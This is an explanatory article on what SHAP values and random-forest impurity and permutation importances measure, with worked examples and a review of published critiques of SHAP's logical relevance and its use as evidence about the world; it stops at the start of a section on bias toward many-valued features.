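# What SHAP values and random-forest importances can and cannot explain about a model

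## How SHAP values and random-forest importances are computed

SHAP values and random-forest importances measure how much each input of a machine-learning model matters. People use them mostly with tables that have one row per patient, borrower or customer and one column per measurement. A model here is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns the values in a row into an output. Each column the model uses is called a feature, such as income or age. The output is usually a score, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will default. Whoever acts on the score adds a threshold. For example, a lender might refuse every applicant whose score exceeds 0.2. SHAP normally divides the score among the features and does not use the threshold.

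SHAP values are local, meaning they concern the prediction for one row, while random-forest importances are global and give each feature a single number for a whole dataset. Two forest importances are in common use, impurity importance and permutation importance, and both depend on how a forest grows.

### Trees and forests

A decision tree sends a row through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature ("is income below 30,000?"), until the row reaches an end point, called a leaf. The prediction is the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf, or their most common class if the outcome is a category. To grow the tree, an algorithm starts with all the training rows in one group, called a node, tries cuts on the features, and keeps the one that makes the two new groups as uniform as possible. It then repeats the search inside each group.

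"Uniform" has an exact meaning. Every node *t* has an impurity *i(t)*. For a numerical outcome this is the variance of the outcome among the node's rows; for categories it is often the Gini index, which is zero when all the rows belong to one class. If a cut sends a fraction *a* of the node's rows to the left and a fraction *b* to the right, it lowers the impurity by

Δ(t) = i(t) − a · i(left) − b · i(right)

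and the algorithm picks the cut with the largest Δ.

Scornet (2020) points out in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that a slight change to one training row can alter a single tree's whole structure. A random forest reduces this instability by combining many trees. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on a bootstrap sample, a random draw of rows with replacement from the training data, and considered only a small random subset of the features at each node. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions, or the class that most trees predict. On a set of 208 sonar readings with 60 features, the individual trees were wrong 31.7% of the time and the forest 15.9%.

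The forest no longer has a rule that anyone can read. Breiman called it "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go", and he offered a measure of feature importance as a first step toward interpreting it.

### Impurity importance and permutation importance

Impurity importance adds up the reductions in impurity that a forest has already recorded while growing. Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

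Imp(j) = (1/T) · Σ p(t) · Δ(t)

where *T* is the number of trees, the sum runs over every node in every tree that splits on feature *j*, and *p(t)* is the fraction of the training rows that reach node *t*. Other names for it are mean decrease in impurity (MDI) and, when the Gini index measures the impurity, Gini importance.

For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and the outcome is 1 only when both are 1, then the outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and has variance 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If a tree splits on X₁ first, half the rows go to a group where the outcome is always 0, and the other half go to a group where it is 1 half the time, with variance 0.25. This split lowers the variance by 0.1875 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and X₁ gets credit for that amount. The tree then splits the mixed group on X₂, which removes that group's variance of 0.25. Half the rows reach this node, so X₂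 gets credit for 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

So X₂ gets twice the importance of X₁, although the two bits play identical roles in the rule. A tree that splits on X₂ first swaps the two values, and only an average over many trees gives both features 0.09375. This happens because the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Scornet found the same pattern in a model that multiplies its features together, where the feature a tree splits on second can receive more importance than the one it splits on first. Scornet concluded that averaging over trees is mandatory when features interact.

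The sum of the importances is easier to interpret than the individual values. Scornet proves that, for any single tree, the impurity importances of all the features add up to the variance of the outcome in the training data minus the tree's remaining squared error on those data. Dividing this sum by the variance gives R², the share of variance that the tree accounts for. In the two-bit case, the sum is 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875, which is the entire variance of the outcome.

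Permutation importance requires a trained model and some rows with known outcomes, but no access to the model's splits. An analyst measures the model's error on those rows, shuffles the values in one column, such as income, while leaving the other columns unchanged, and measures the error again. The rise in error is the importance score for income. The analyst then restores the column and repeats the process with the next one.

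Breiman's version uses the bootstrap. Each random draw leaves out about a third of the training rows, and these are the "out-of-bag" rows for the tree trained on that draw. He shuffled a feature's values among each tree's out-of-bag rows, ran the rows down that tree, and then compared the majority prediction for each row with its true class. He reported the percentage increase in the error rate, while Scornet describes the score as the difference between the two errors. In the two-bit case, a shuffle gives each row a random value of X₁. The prediction is wrong only if X₂ is 1 and the new X₁ differs from the old one, which happens in a quarter of the rows. The error rises from 0 to 25%, so X₁ scores 25 points, and by the same reasoning so does X₂.

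In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that used only that vote had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as with all sixteen. In his diabetes data, the second feature scored highest by far, followed by the eighth and then the sixth. With the second feature alone, the error was 29.7%. Adding the eighth lowered it only to 29.4%, while adding the sixth instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to the eighth feature carrying some of the same information as the second. The forest used the eighth feature, so shuffling it raised the error, but it added little to what the second already provided.

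The two importances also use different data. Impurity importance is computed from the rows that the algorithm used to choose the cuts, and *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) warns that this can lead to severe overfitting. For example, if a column contains only random numbers, some cut on it deep in a tree, where few rows are left in a node, will separate the training outcomes a little by chance. This raises the column's importance, and raises it more if the column has many distinct values to cut between. Shuffling the same column among unseen rows should leave the error about the same, because the chance pattern does not carry over to those rows.

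### Shapley's formula

SHAP originated in economics. In the 1950s, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among its members when each member's usefulness depends on who else is in the group. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

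One way to picture the calculation is to let the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and to pay each of them the amount by which their arrival raises what the group can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of this payment over all possible orders. If *v(S)* stands for what a set of players *S* can earn without the others, *n* for the number of players and *s* for the number in *S*, the value of player *i* is

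φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

with the sum running over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The factor with the factorials is simply the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Shapley's formula is justified by the axioms it satisfies. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) lists four. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the total. Symmetry means that two players who would add the same amount to every possible group receive the same share. The null player axiom means that a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Strong monotonicity means that if a player adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another, the player's share in the first game must be at least as large as in the second. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only Shapley's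 formula satisfies all four. Shapley had derived the formula from a different list, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Linearity means that a player's share in two games added together is the sum of the player's shares in each.

Two different lists of axioms lead to the same formula, which is a good argument for it. But the axioms determine how to split the winnings once someone has specified what every group can earn, not where those amounts come from.

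### SHAP: the same formula for one prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats the features as players and a single prediction as the game. For a given row, *v(S)* is the model's expected output given only the values of the features in *S*. This is the average prediction, or base value, when no features are known, and the model's actual output when all of them are. By efficiency, the features' SHAP values add up to the actual output minus the base value.

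A model usually cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so the software fills them in with values from a set of rows called the background data, runs the model on the completed rows, and averages the outputs. Marginal SHAP draws these values without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP draws values that are likely given those features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the two agree only when the features are independent.

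The two bits are independent, so the example can go ahead without that choice. The model outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, and the row to explain is (1, 1). With nothing known, the expected output is 0.25. If only X₁ = 1 is known, the other bit decides, and the expected output is 0.5. The same holds if only X₂ = 1 is known. With both known the output is 1. There are two orders to average over:

- X₁ first, then X₂: X₁ raises the expectation from 0.25 to 0.5 and gets 0.25; X₂ raises it from 0.5 to 1 and gets 0.5.
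- X₂ first, then X₁: X₂ gets 0.25 and X₁ gets 0.5.

Each feature's contribution averages 0.375, and the two add up to 0.75, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.25. The same calculation applies to the other three rows.

| Row (X₁, X₂) | Output | Gap from 0.25 | SHAP value of X₁ | SHAP value of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | +0.75 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
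| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

In the row (1, 0), X₁ has a positive SHAP value even though the output is 0, its minimum. When X₁ comes first, it raises the expected output to 0.5, and X₂ = 0 then lowers it to 0. When X₂ comes first, the expected output is already 0, so X₁ adds zero.

Lundberg and Lee restate the axioms for this setting as three properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency and means that the base value plus the SHAP values equals the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a value of zero. Consistency corresponds to strong monotonicity and means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others, the feature's SHAP value must not fall. Consistency is the property that earlier methods tended to violate. Among methods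 that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties, once *v* is defined.

The Saabas method, an older technique for trees that never appeared in a formal publication, follows a row's path through the tree and assigns each change in the expected output to the feature tested at that point. For the row (1, 1), in a tree that tests X₁ first, this gives 0.25 to X₁ and 0.5 to X₂, which is the result for the first of the two orders above, with no averaging. The values still add up to the right total, but as *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out, the method fails consistency. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found that in larger "AND" rules, too, tests near the top of the tree got much less credit than tests near the bottom, though every feature in such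 a rule should get equal credit.

Averaging over all orders takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every feature added. For models in general, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which approximates SHAP values by evaluating the model on a sample of feature sets and fitting a weighted linear regression. For trees, TreeSHAP uses the tree's structure to compute exact values in polynomial rather than exponential time. Lundberg and colleagues present it in a program called TreeExplainer. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, they estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably stable explanations, and more than three years to also separate out interactions. TreeSHAP's speed makes it practical to explain every row in a dataset, which every global SHAP plot requires.

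Sutera and colleagues proved that impurity importance is itself a Shapley value under special conditions: categorical features, unlimited data, an unlimited number of trees, and trees that choose the feature for each split entirely at random. This Shapley value divides up information about the true outcome, whereas SHAP divides up the model's output, which may be right or wrong. An ordinary forest picks the best feature from several candidates at each node, and Sutera and colleagues show that its importances can then violate symmetry and strong monotonicity.

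### From single predictions to plots

The usual global score from SHAP is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's SHAP values across all rows, ignoring sign. A bar chart then ranks the features by this score. In the two-bit case, the absolute values for X₁ are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, so its bar has length 0.25, as does the bar for X₂. The score has to ignore sign because the signed values in the table average to exactly zero.

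The chart no longer shows whether a high value of the feature pushes the prediction up or down, or how much the effect varies from row to row. A bar of 0.25 could mean an effect of 0.25 in every row, or an effect of 1 in a quarter of the rows and none in the rest.

The summary plot restores this information. It has one horizontal strip per feature and one dot per row of data, positioned by SHAP value and coloured by feature value. Dots that would overlap pile up, so the strip is thicker where an effect is more common. Lundberg and colleagues drew one for a model of mortality risk built on data from 14,407 Americans, with 79 features. The model used gradient boosting, another way of combining trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Many medical tests had short bars in the bar chart but long tails to the right in the summary plot, because the result hardly affected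 the predicted risk for most people but raised it sharply for a few.

The summary plot doesn't link a person's dot for blood pressure to the same person's dot for age, so readers can't tell which effects occur together. It also doesn't show why two people with the same blood pressure, and so dots of the same colour, appear at different places along the strip.

A dependence plot shows one feature at a time, with a dot for each row. The horizontal axis shows the feature's value, and the vertical axis shows its SHAP value. If the feature acted alone, rows with the same feature value would have the same SHAP value, so vertical scatter indicates an interaction. Many people in the mortality data had a systolic blood pressure of 180, and their dots spread out vertically because the model attached more risk to high pressure in younger people than in older ones. The two-bit model is a simple example,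 with dots at 0.125 and 0.375 above X₁ = 1. Because the scatter alone doesn't show which other feature is responsible, analysts usually colour the dots by one candidate and look for a pattern. This works for pairs but becomes hard to read when several features are involved at once.

Lundberg and colleagues also compute SHAP interaction values, which split each feature's SHAP value into a main effect and a share of its joint effect with each other feature. For the row (1, 1), each bit's SHAP value of 0.375 splits into a main effect of 0.25 and a 0.125 share of the joint effect. The result is a table of numbers for each prediction, rather than the short list that plain SHAP gives.

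### Where the scores do what one would hope

All these scores have a clear meaning for additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each and so contain no interactions. If the features are also independent, learning a feature's value shifts the expected output by the same amount whichever other features are already known. That amount is the feature's own term minus the term's average. Every difference in Shapley's formula equals this amount, so the SHAP value does too. For a linear model, as Lundberg and Lee note, it is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

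A model with output 2A + B, where A and B are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, has an average output of 1.5. For a row with A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, the output is 2.0, and the SHAP values are 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 for A and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for B. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the row's output and the average, and each depends only on its own feature.

Scornet proved the matching result for impurity importance. If the true relationship is additive and the features are independent, each feature's score approaches the variance of its own term as the amount of data grows. For 2A + B, these variances are 4/12 and 1/12, so A gets 80% of the total and B gets 20%. This is the only sensible division, because the variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. Under the same conditions, permutation importance approaches twice the variance of each term if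 accuracy is measured by squared error.

Even in this well-behaved case, the bars for A and B in the chart of mean absolute SHAP values have lengths 0.5 and 0.25, a ratio of two to one, while the forest importances have a ratio of four to one. The ratios differ because variance squares the effects and the mean absolute value does not. Someone who read both sets of numbers as percentages of "importance" would wrongly think that the methods disagreed.

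Scornet's theorem holds only if the trees stop growing while their leaves still hold many rows. In fully grown trees, the impurity importances add up to the variance of the true relationship plus the variance of the noise. If the outcome were 2A + B plus noise with a variance of 1, about 70% of the total that such trees distribute among the features would be noise. Breiman's method for classification grows trees to their maximum size, and his regression runs stopped splitting only at nodes with fewer than five rows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover forests grown in the standard way, and Scornet advises never taking impurity importances from fully grown trees.

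When features are dependent or their effects are not additive, there is no single correct division for a score to recover, and Scornet calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined" in such cases. The two-bit rule is one of them. Each bit on its own would raise the expected output by 0.25, so the base value of 0.25 and these two separate effects account for 0.75 of the final 1. The remaining 0.25 appears only when both bits are 1, but SHAP gives half of it to each, as the symmetry axiom requires.

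## What it means to call a feature important

Someone who calls income "important" to a lender's model could mean that income moved this applicant's score, that it helps the model predict defaults accurately, that the decision about this applicant logically depends on it, or that it affects whether people actually default. A feature can be important in one of these four senses and not in the others, and each score from the previous section fits at most one of them.

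SHAP values fit the first sense because they divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, whether or not the prediction is right. Permutation importance fits the second because it measures how much accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled across rows. Impurity importance also fits the second, but only for the training data.

These two senses differ whenever a model uses a feature it should ignore. Suppose the true outcome is B but the model outputs A + B, where A and B are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both features have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.25, since both move the output equally. Shuffling B raises the average squared error from 1/3 to 1/2. Shuffling A leaves the error at 1/3, because the shuffled values add as much noise as the original ones, so A's permutation importance is zero.

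The first and third senses differ in the two-bit model, whose output is 1 only if both bits are 1. In the row (1, 0), X₂ = 0 fixes the output at 0 whatever the value of X₁, yet X₁ has a SHAP value of +0.125.

No score in the previous section measures importance in the fourth sense, because analysts compute them all from a model and past data without changing anything in the world. In a model that predicts default, the number of calls a borrower gets from debt collectors might have large SHAP values, and shuffling it might greatly reduce the model's accuracy, but banning the calls would not make borrowers any more able to repay.

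### Whether Shapley's axioms justify SHAP

The usual argument for SHAP is a theorem that only Shapley's formula satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept the theorem but deny that it makes SHAP values a measure of importance.

Kumar and colleagues begin with the choice of game, which the axioms leave open. The analyst must choose between marginal and conditional SHAP, which they call a catch-22. Marginal SHAP runs the model on rows that could never occur. For example, if one column is the product of two others, the filled-in rows will almost always break that rule, and the model's outputs for them depend on how it extrapolates. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible rows, but it requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, and it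 can assign importance to a feature that the model does not use.

Conditional SHAP also depends on which columns the analyst includes in the calculation. Suppose the data for the two-bit model gain a third column, X₃, which copies X₂ in every row. The model's output stays the same in every row that can occur, but for a row of three ones, X₁'s value rises from 0.375 to 0.417, while X₂ and X₃ get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together.

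Kumar and colleagues discuss two answers from defenders of Shapley values. Merrick and Taly prefer the marginal version because it never credits a feature that cannot change the output. Frye and colleagues would drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Under this version, if the analyst knows that X₃ merely copies X₂, then X₂ gets the full 0.333 and X₃ gets nothing, while X₁ stays at 0.417. Both answers are sensible, but each relies on a reason from outside the axioms, which Kumar and colleagues say is necessary. They add that the result of Frye's version depends on how much the analyst already knows about causes.

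Even when the features are independent and the choice of game does not matter, Kumar and colleagues object to linearity (which they call additivity), the axiom about the sum of two games. It is hard to say what adding two games means here, and they cite a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein that describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient". Without the axiom, one could give nothing to features that never matter and split the gap equally among the rest. For the model 2A + B and the row (0.9, 0.2), A and B would then get 0.25 each, where SHAP gives 0.8 and −0.3. SHAP's division is much more informative in this case, and Kumar and colleagues agree that the axiom suits additive models, but they doubt that it suits any others.

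Young derived the same formula from axioms that don't include linearity, which partly answers the objection. But the formula gives odd results for models that are not additive. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. With two features and the row (5, 0.2), the output is 1. If either feature is unknown, the expected output is 0, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.5, as it would in any other row with a product of 1. Yet adding 1 to the second feature would raise the output to 6, while adding 1 to the first would raise it only to 1.2.

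The equal split can be justified because replacing either feature with its average would eliminate the whole output. It is useless only for finding out which change would move the output most, and Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to that purpose.

The rest of their argument draws on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not match any real case. The two-bit model's average output is 0.25, for example, but its output for every row is 0 or 1. Merrick and Taly's version solves this problem by letting the analyst choose the rows for the comparison. But it still averages many partial comparisons, only one of which changes a single feature of the actual row, so the result is a poor guide to how someone could get a different decision.

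Kumar and colleagues also use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. At certain temperatures, a beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both, people would rather explain its long wings by the temperature, which was necessary, than by either mutation, which was not. Kumar and colleagues regard this preference as fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit among all three conditions, but the conflict is smaller than they suggest. If the conditions are independent and each is present half the time, SHAP gives the temperature 0.458 and each mutation 0.083 for this beetle. This ranking matches Lipton's, although a reader cannot tell from the values that the temperature was necessary and that one mutation would have been enough at that temperature.

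Kumar and colleagues show that the axioms alone do not make SHAP the correct measure of importance. An analyst also needs a reason for choosing a particular game, and a use for which the numbers are informative. Their objections do not refute the narrower claim that SHAP values account for the difference between a prediction and a stated average. Kumar and colleagues also allow for "narrowly constrained settings" in which the values have a clear interpretation.

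### Features that make no difference to a prediction

A more recent line of criticism compares SHAP values with what logic implies about a model. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, start from the idea of a guarantee. For a model κ and a row v, a set of features S guarantees the prediction if

κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on the features in S.

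An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The relevant features are also exactly those that appear in the minimal sets of features whose change could alter the prediction. In the row (1, 0) of the two-bit model, the only abductive explanation is {X₂}, so X₁ is irrelevant.

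Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a decision tree with four binary features, which one can picture as an alarm with an on-off switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds only if the switch is on and exactly one sensor fires. In the case being explained, the switch is on but no sensor fires, so the alarm is silent. With all three sensors quiet, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. Each sensor is relevant, because the alarm would sound if that sensor alone fired.

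If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/16. The SHAP value is then +0.172 for the switch and −0.120 for each sensor, so the switch has the largest value of the four even though it is irrelevant. Its value comes from sets in which the states of some sensors are still unknown. For example, learning only that the switch is on doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence of the switch's score based on the signs of the SHAP values. On that defence, the switch made an alarm more likely than average, and the quiet sensors more than cancelled this. They object that the switch neither helped keep the alarm silent nor could have set it off. They also found models in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose SHAP value has the same sign.

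*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an even simpler example, with two binary features and a numerical output.

| X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the row (1, 1), X₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so X₁ is relevant and X₂ is not. The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if only X₁ is known, 1.25 if only X₂ is known, and 1 if both are known. There are two orders:

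- X₁ first, then X₂: X₁ gets 0.25 and X₂ gets 0.
- X₂ first, then X₁: X₂ gets 0.5 and X₁ gets −0.25.

X₁'s two contributions cancel, so its SHAP value is 0, while X₂'s is 0.25. X₂ therefore gets all the credit, even though X₁ alone determines the output. Spreading the outputs in the first two rows further apart can make X₂'s value arbitrarily large while X₁'s stays at zero. Létoffé and colleagues devised this family of examples to answer the complaint that earlier ones treated class labels as numbers. They also constructed models with continuous inputs and smooth outputs that have the same problem.

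To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 99.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero SHAP value in at least one of the 16 rows. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one row of 61.7% of the functions, and ranked first in at least one row of 1.9%. Of the roughly 1.05 million rows across all the functions, about 10% had an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, and 0.16% had an irrelevant feature in first place.

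Most of these functions are unlike any model that someone would train. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva had therefore also tested decision trees trained on six public datasets with six to ten features each. The share of rows in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3% to 59%, and exceeded half in three of the six datasets, so the problem also occurs in trained models. However, the datasets are small, all their features are binary, and the calculation treats every combination of values as equally likely, so the percentages may not apply to a lender's or a hospital's model.

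### Scores built on guarantees

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute these results to the game SHAP uses, not to Shapley's formula. Their corrected scores keep the formula but replace the expected output with a value *v(S)* that is 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise.

In the table above, a set guarantees the output for the row (1, 1) exactly when it contains X₁, so X₁ gets a corrected score of 1 and X₂ gets 0. For the quiet alarm, a set guarantees the output only if it contains all three sensors, so each sensor gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. Relabeling the classes doesn't change the scores, and they also work for classes with no numerical order, such as types of flower.

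However, corrected scores do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They are never negative, because if knowing some features guarantees a prediction, knowing more cannot undo the guarantee. In the two-bit model, each bit gets 0.5 both in the row (1, 1), where both bits are necessary for the output of 1, and in the row (0, 0), where either bit alone guarantees the output of 0. SHAP gives each bit +0.375 in the first row and −0.125 in the second. To use corrected scores with numerical outputs, the analyst must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

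Corrected scores are also hard to compute, because for a complex model it can be infeasible to check whether a set of features guarantees a prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) presents a program called nuSHAP that checks a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the same program and reports running times similar to those of SHAP. On the paper's image dataset, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281. The sampled guarantee is weaker, because it holds automatically when no other row in the sample shares the values in question, whatever the model would do with inputs outside the sample.

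One can object to this criticism that Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, not to measure logical relevance. SHAP divides that gap correctly in every counterexample. The counterexamples also don't violate the null player axiom, because the alarm's switch adds something to several sets of features.

The critics can reply that people have claimed more than this. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which introduced Shapley values for single predictions and stated that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. As most readers would understand those words, the alarm's switch had no influence on the silence, yet its value is not zero.

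The objection is right about SHAP's definition, and the critics are right about how people are likely to read it. A feature can have a non-zero SHAP value without having mattered to the decision in the third sense, and it can have mattered in that sense even if its value is zero. Still, logical relevance is not the better standard for every purpose. It ignores probability, so a feature counts as relevant even if it could change the prediction only in combination with values that almost nobody has. A developer who wants to know what usually drives a model's scores might reasonably prefer SHAP, while someone who must defend a particular refusal has more use for the guarantee that logical relevance provides.

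### Why methods disagree

Analysts who apply several importance methods to the same model often get different rankings of its features. Krishna and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Some of the disagreement comes from estimation error, but the rest would remain even if every method were exact, because the methods measure different things.

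LIME, the main alternative to SHAP for explaining single predictions, samples points around a row, fits a simple linear model to the outputs there, and reports the coefficients, which approximate the slope of the output along each feature. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that LIME recovers the weights of a linear model if the features are independent and normally distributed, the sample is very large, and the analyst turns off LIME's usual grouping of values into bins. For the model 2A + B, the slopes are 2 and 1 in every row. In the row (0.9, 0.2), the SHAP values are 0.8 and −0.3. The two methods give B opposite signs, and both are correct. Raising B would raise the output, but B is below average in this row, so the output is lower than it would be if B were average.

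SHAP and nuSHAP also differ by definition, and Létoffé and colleagues measured the difference in their 2026 paper. They explained 50 rows from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images of handwritten digits, giving nuSHAP the same sampled inputs that SHAP had used. They then compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap varied widely. It was 0.84 for the small iris dataset, between 0.3 and 0.4 for the adult dataset, and 0 for the digits. For a DNA dataset, it was either 0.17 or 0.43, depending on whether the ranking of SHAP values took account of their signs.

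Estimation error can also be large. In a 2023 experiment with six datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the public SHAP tool's output with exact Shapley values for the same game, so both used the same definition. The tool's ranking of the features matched the exact ranking in only 3.5% of 3,200 rows. This test is demanding, because one misplaced pair counts as a failure. In 70% of the rows, the tool got no more than eight pairs wrong, out of 15 pairs in the smallest datasets and 45 in the largest. Still, differences of this size could easily be mistaken for a disagreement between two methods.

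Neither experiment shows how much of the disagreement in practice comes from definitions. A model with a known formula can help separate the two sources, because the analyst can work out what each method should give. A gap between those exact values, like the opposite signs for B, comes from the definitions, and more computing will not remove it. Averaging such results, or counting how many methods rank a feature first, would be a mistake. The analyst has to decide which quantity matters and use the method that measures it.

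### Reading SHAP values as evidence about the world

Ragodos and colleagues searched the business literature from 2018 to 2024, found more than 700 papers that cited SHAP or LIME, and collected 150 that used either method to explain a model. SHAP appeared in 91% of these and LIME in 14%. In 42% of the 150 papers, the researchers clearly treated the explanations as evidence about the data, not just about the model. Another 15% were ambiguous. About three quarters of the clear cases were published in leading journals.

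Most of the claims were that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, that one feature matters more than another, or that certain features matter most. One paper used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used it to infer what satisfies hotel guests. A third recommended a machine-learning model combined with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard regression method in economics.

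To test such inferences, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features. They wrote the approval rule, so they knew each feature's marginal effect, meaning how much an applicant's chances change with that feature. The rule was linear, which should make it easy to recover. They trained a neural network that predicted approvals with 86% accuracy and used SHAP to explain its predictions for 100 applicants. They then checked whether the SHAP values had the right signs, ranked the features correctly, and identified the most important ones. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and ranking.

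They then repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets with 3 to 100 features, all independent, and no noise in the outcomes. The models' accuracy ranged from 82% to 99%. With more than 20 features, the SHAP values generally had the right sign less than half the time.

Much of this failure follows from how SHAP values are defined. Even in a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value has the opposite sign to the feature's weight whenever the feature's value is below average. If half the rows are below average, about half the SHAP values will have the "wrong" sign, even for a model that has learned the true rule perfectly. For example, a simulated applicant named John had no late payments, and this gave him his largest positive SHAP value. That makes sense as an explanation of his score, but someone who concluded from it that late payments improve an applicant's chances would have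 the effect backwards.

Other errors came from the model. John was married, which slightly improved his chances under the true rule, but the SHAP value for this feature was negative. He was above average on it, so the definition of SHAP values cannot explain the negative sign. Ragodos and colleagues point out that many rules can predict almost equally well, and a network may learn one that uses the features differently from the true rule. In their simulation, marriage also made an applicant more likely to have a cosigner, and such links between features made it harder to recover the effect of each.

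Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average removes the error that comes from the definition. This correction raised the rank correlation between SHAP and the true effects from near zero to about 0.6, although the signs for marriage and cosigners got worse. The explanations also improved on all three tests as the network's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.93 and then 0.99, but even the best network did not give reliable signs for every feature. AUC measures how well a model separates approvals from refusals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

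The sign test understates what a careful reader can learn from SHAP values. A reader can see from the colours in a summary plot that having few late payments raises the score and having many lowers it. But the researchers whom Ragodos and colleagues quote often did not read the values this way. One paper stated that positive SHAP values mean that a variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, which is the reading the test shows to be unsafe.

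Even a perfect score on these tests would not establish importance in the fourth sense. Ragodos and colleagues note that marginal effects only describe the data, and that treating them as causes requires further assumptions, such as that no relevant variable is missing. For example, calls from debt collectors would have a strong marginal effect in a lender's records because borrowers in trouble receive more of them.

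Researchers disagree about what this means for studies that already rely on SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its "demonstrated effectiveness", its use in leading journals, and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigor, and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions of publications based on SHAP. Ragodos and colleagues would still let researchers use SHAP to come up with hypotheses about the world if they test them by other means.

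## Why random forests overrate some kinds of feature

Impurity importance is meant to measure how much a feature helps a forest predict an outcome, but it also rises with the number of different values the feature can take. As a result, a column of random numbers can outrank a yes-or-no column that does predict the outcome. This bias can affect any table that mixes continuous columns, such as income, with categorical ones, such as marital status.

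### Chance gains from many split points

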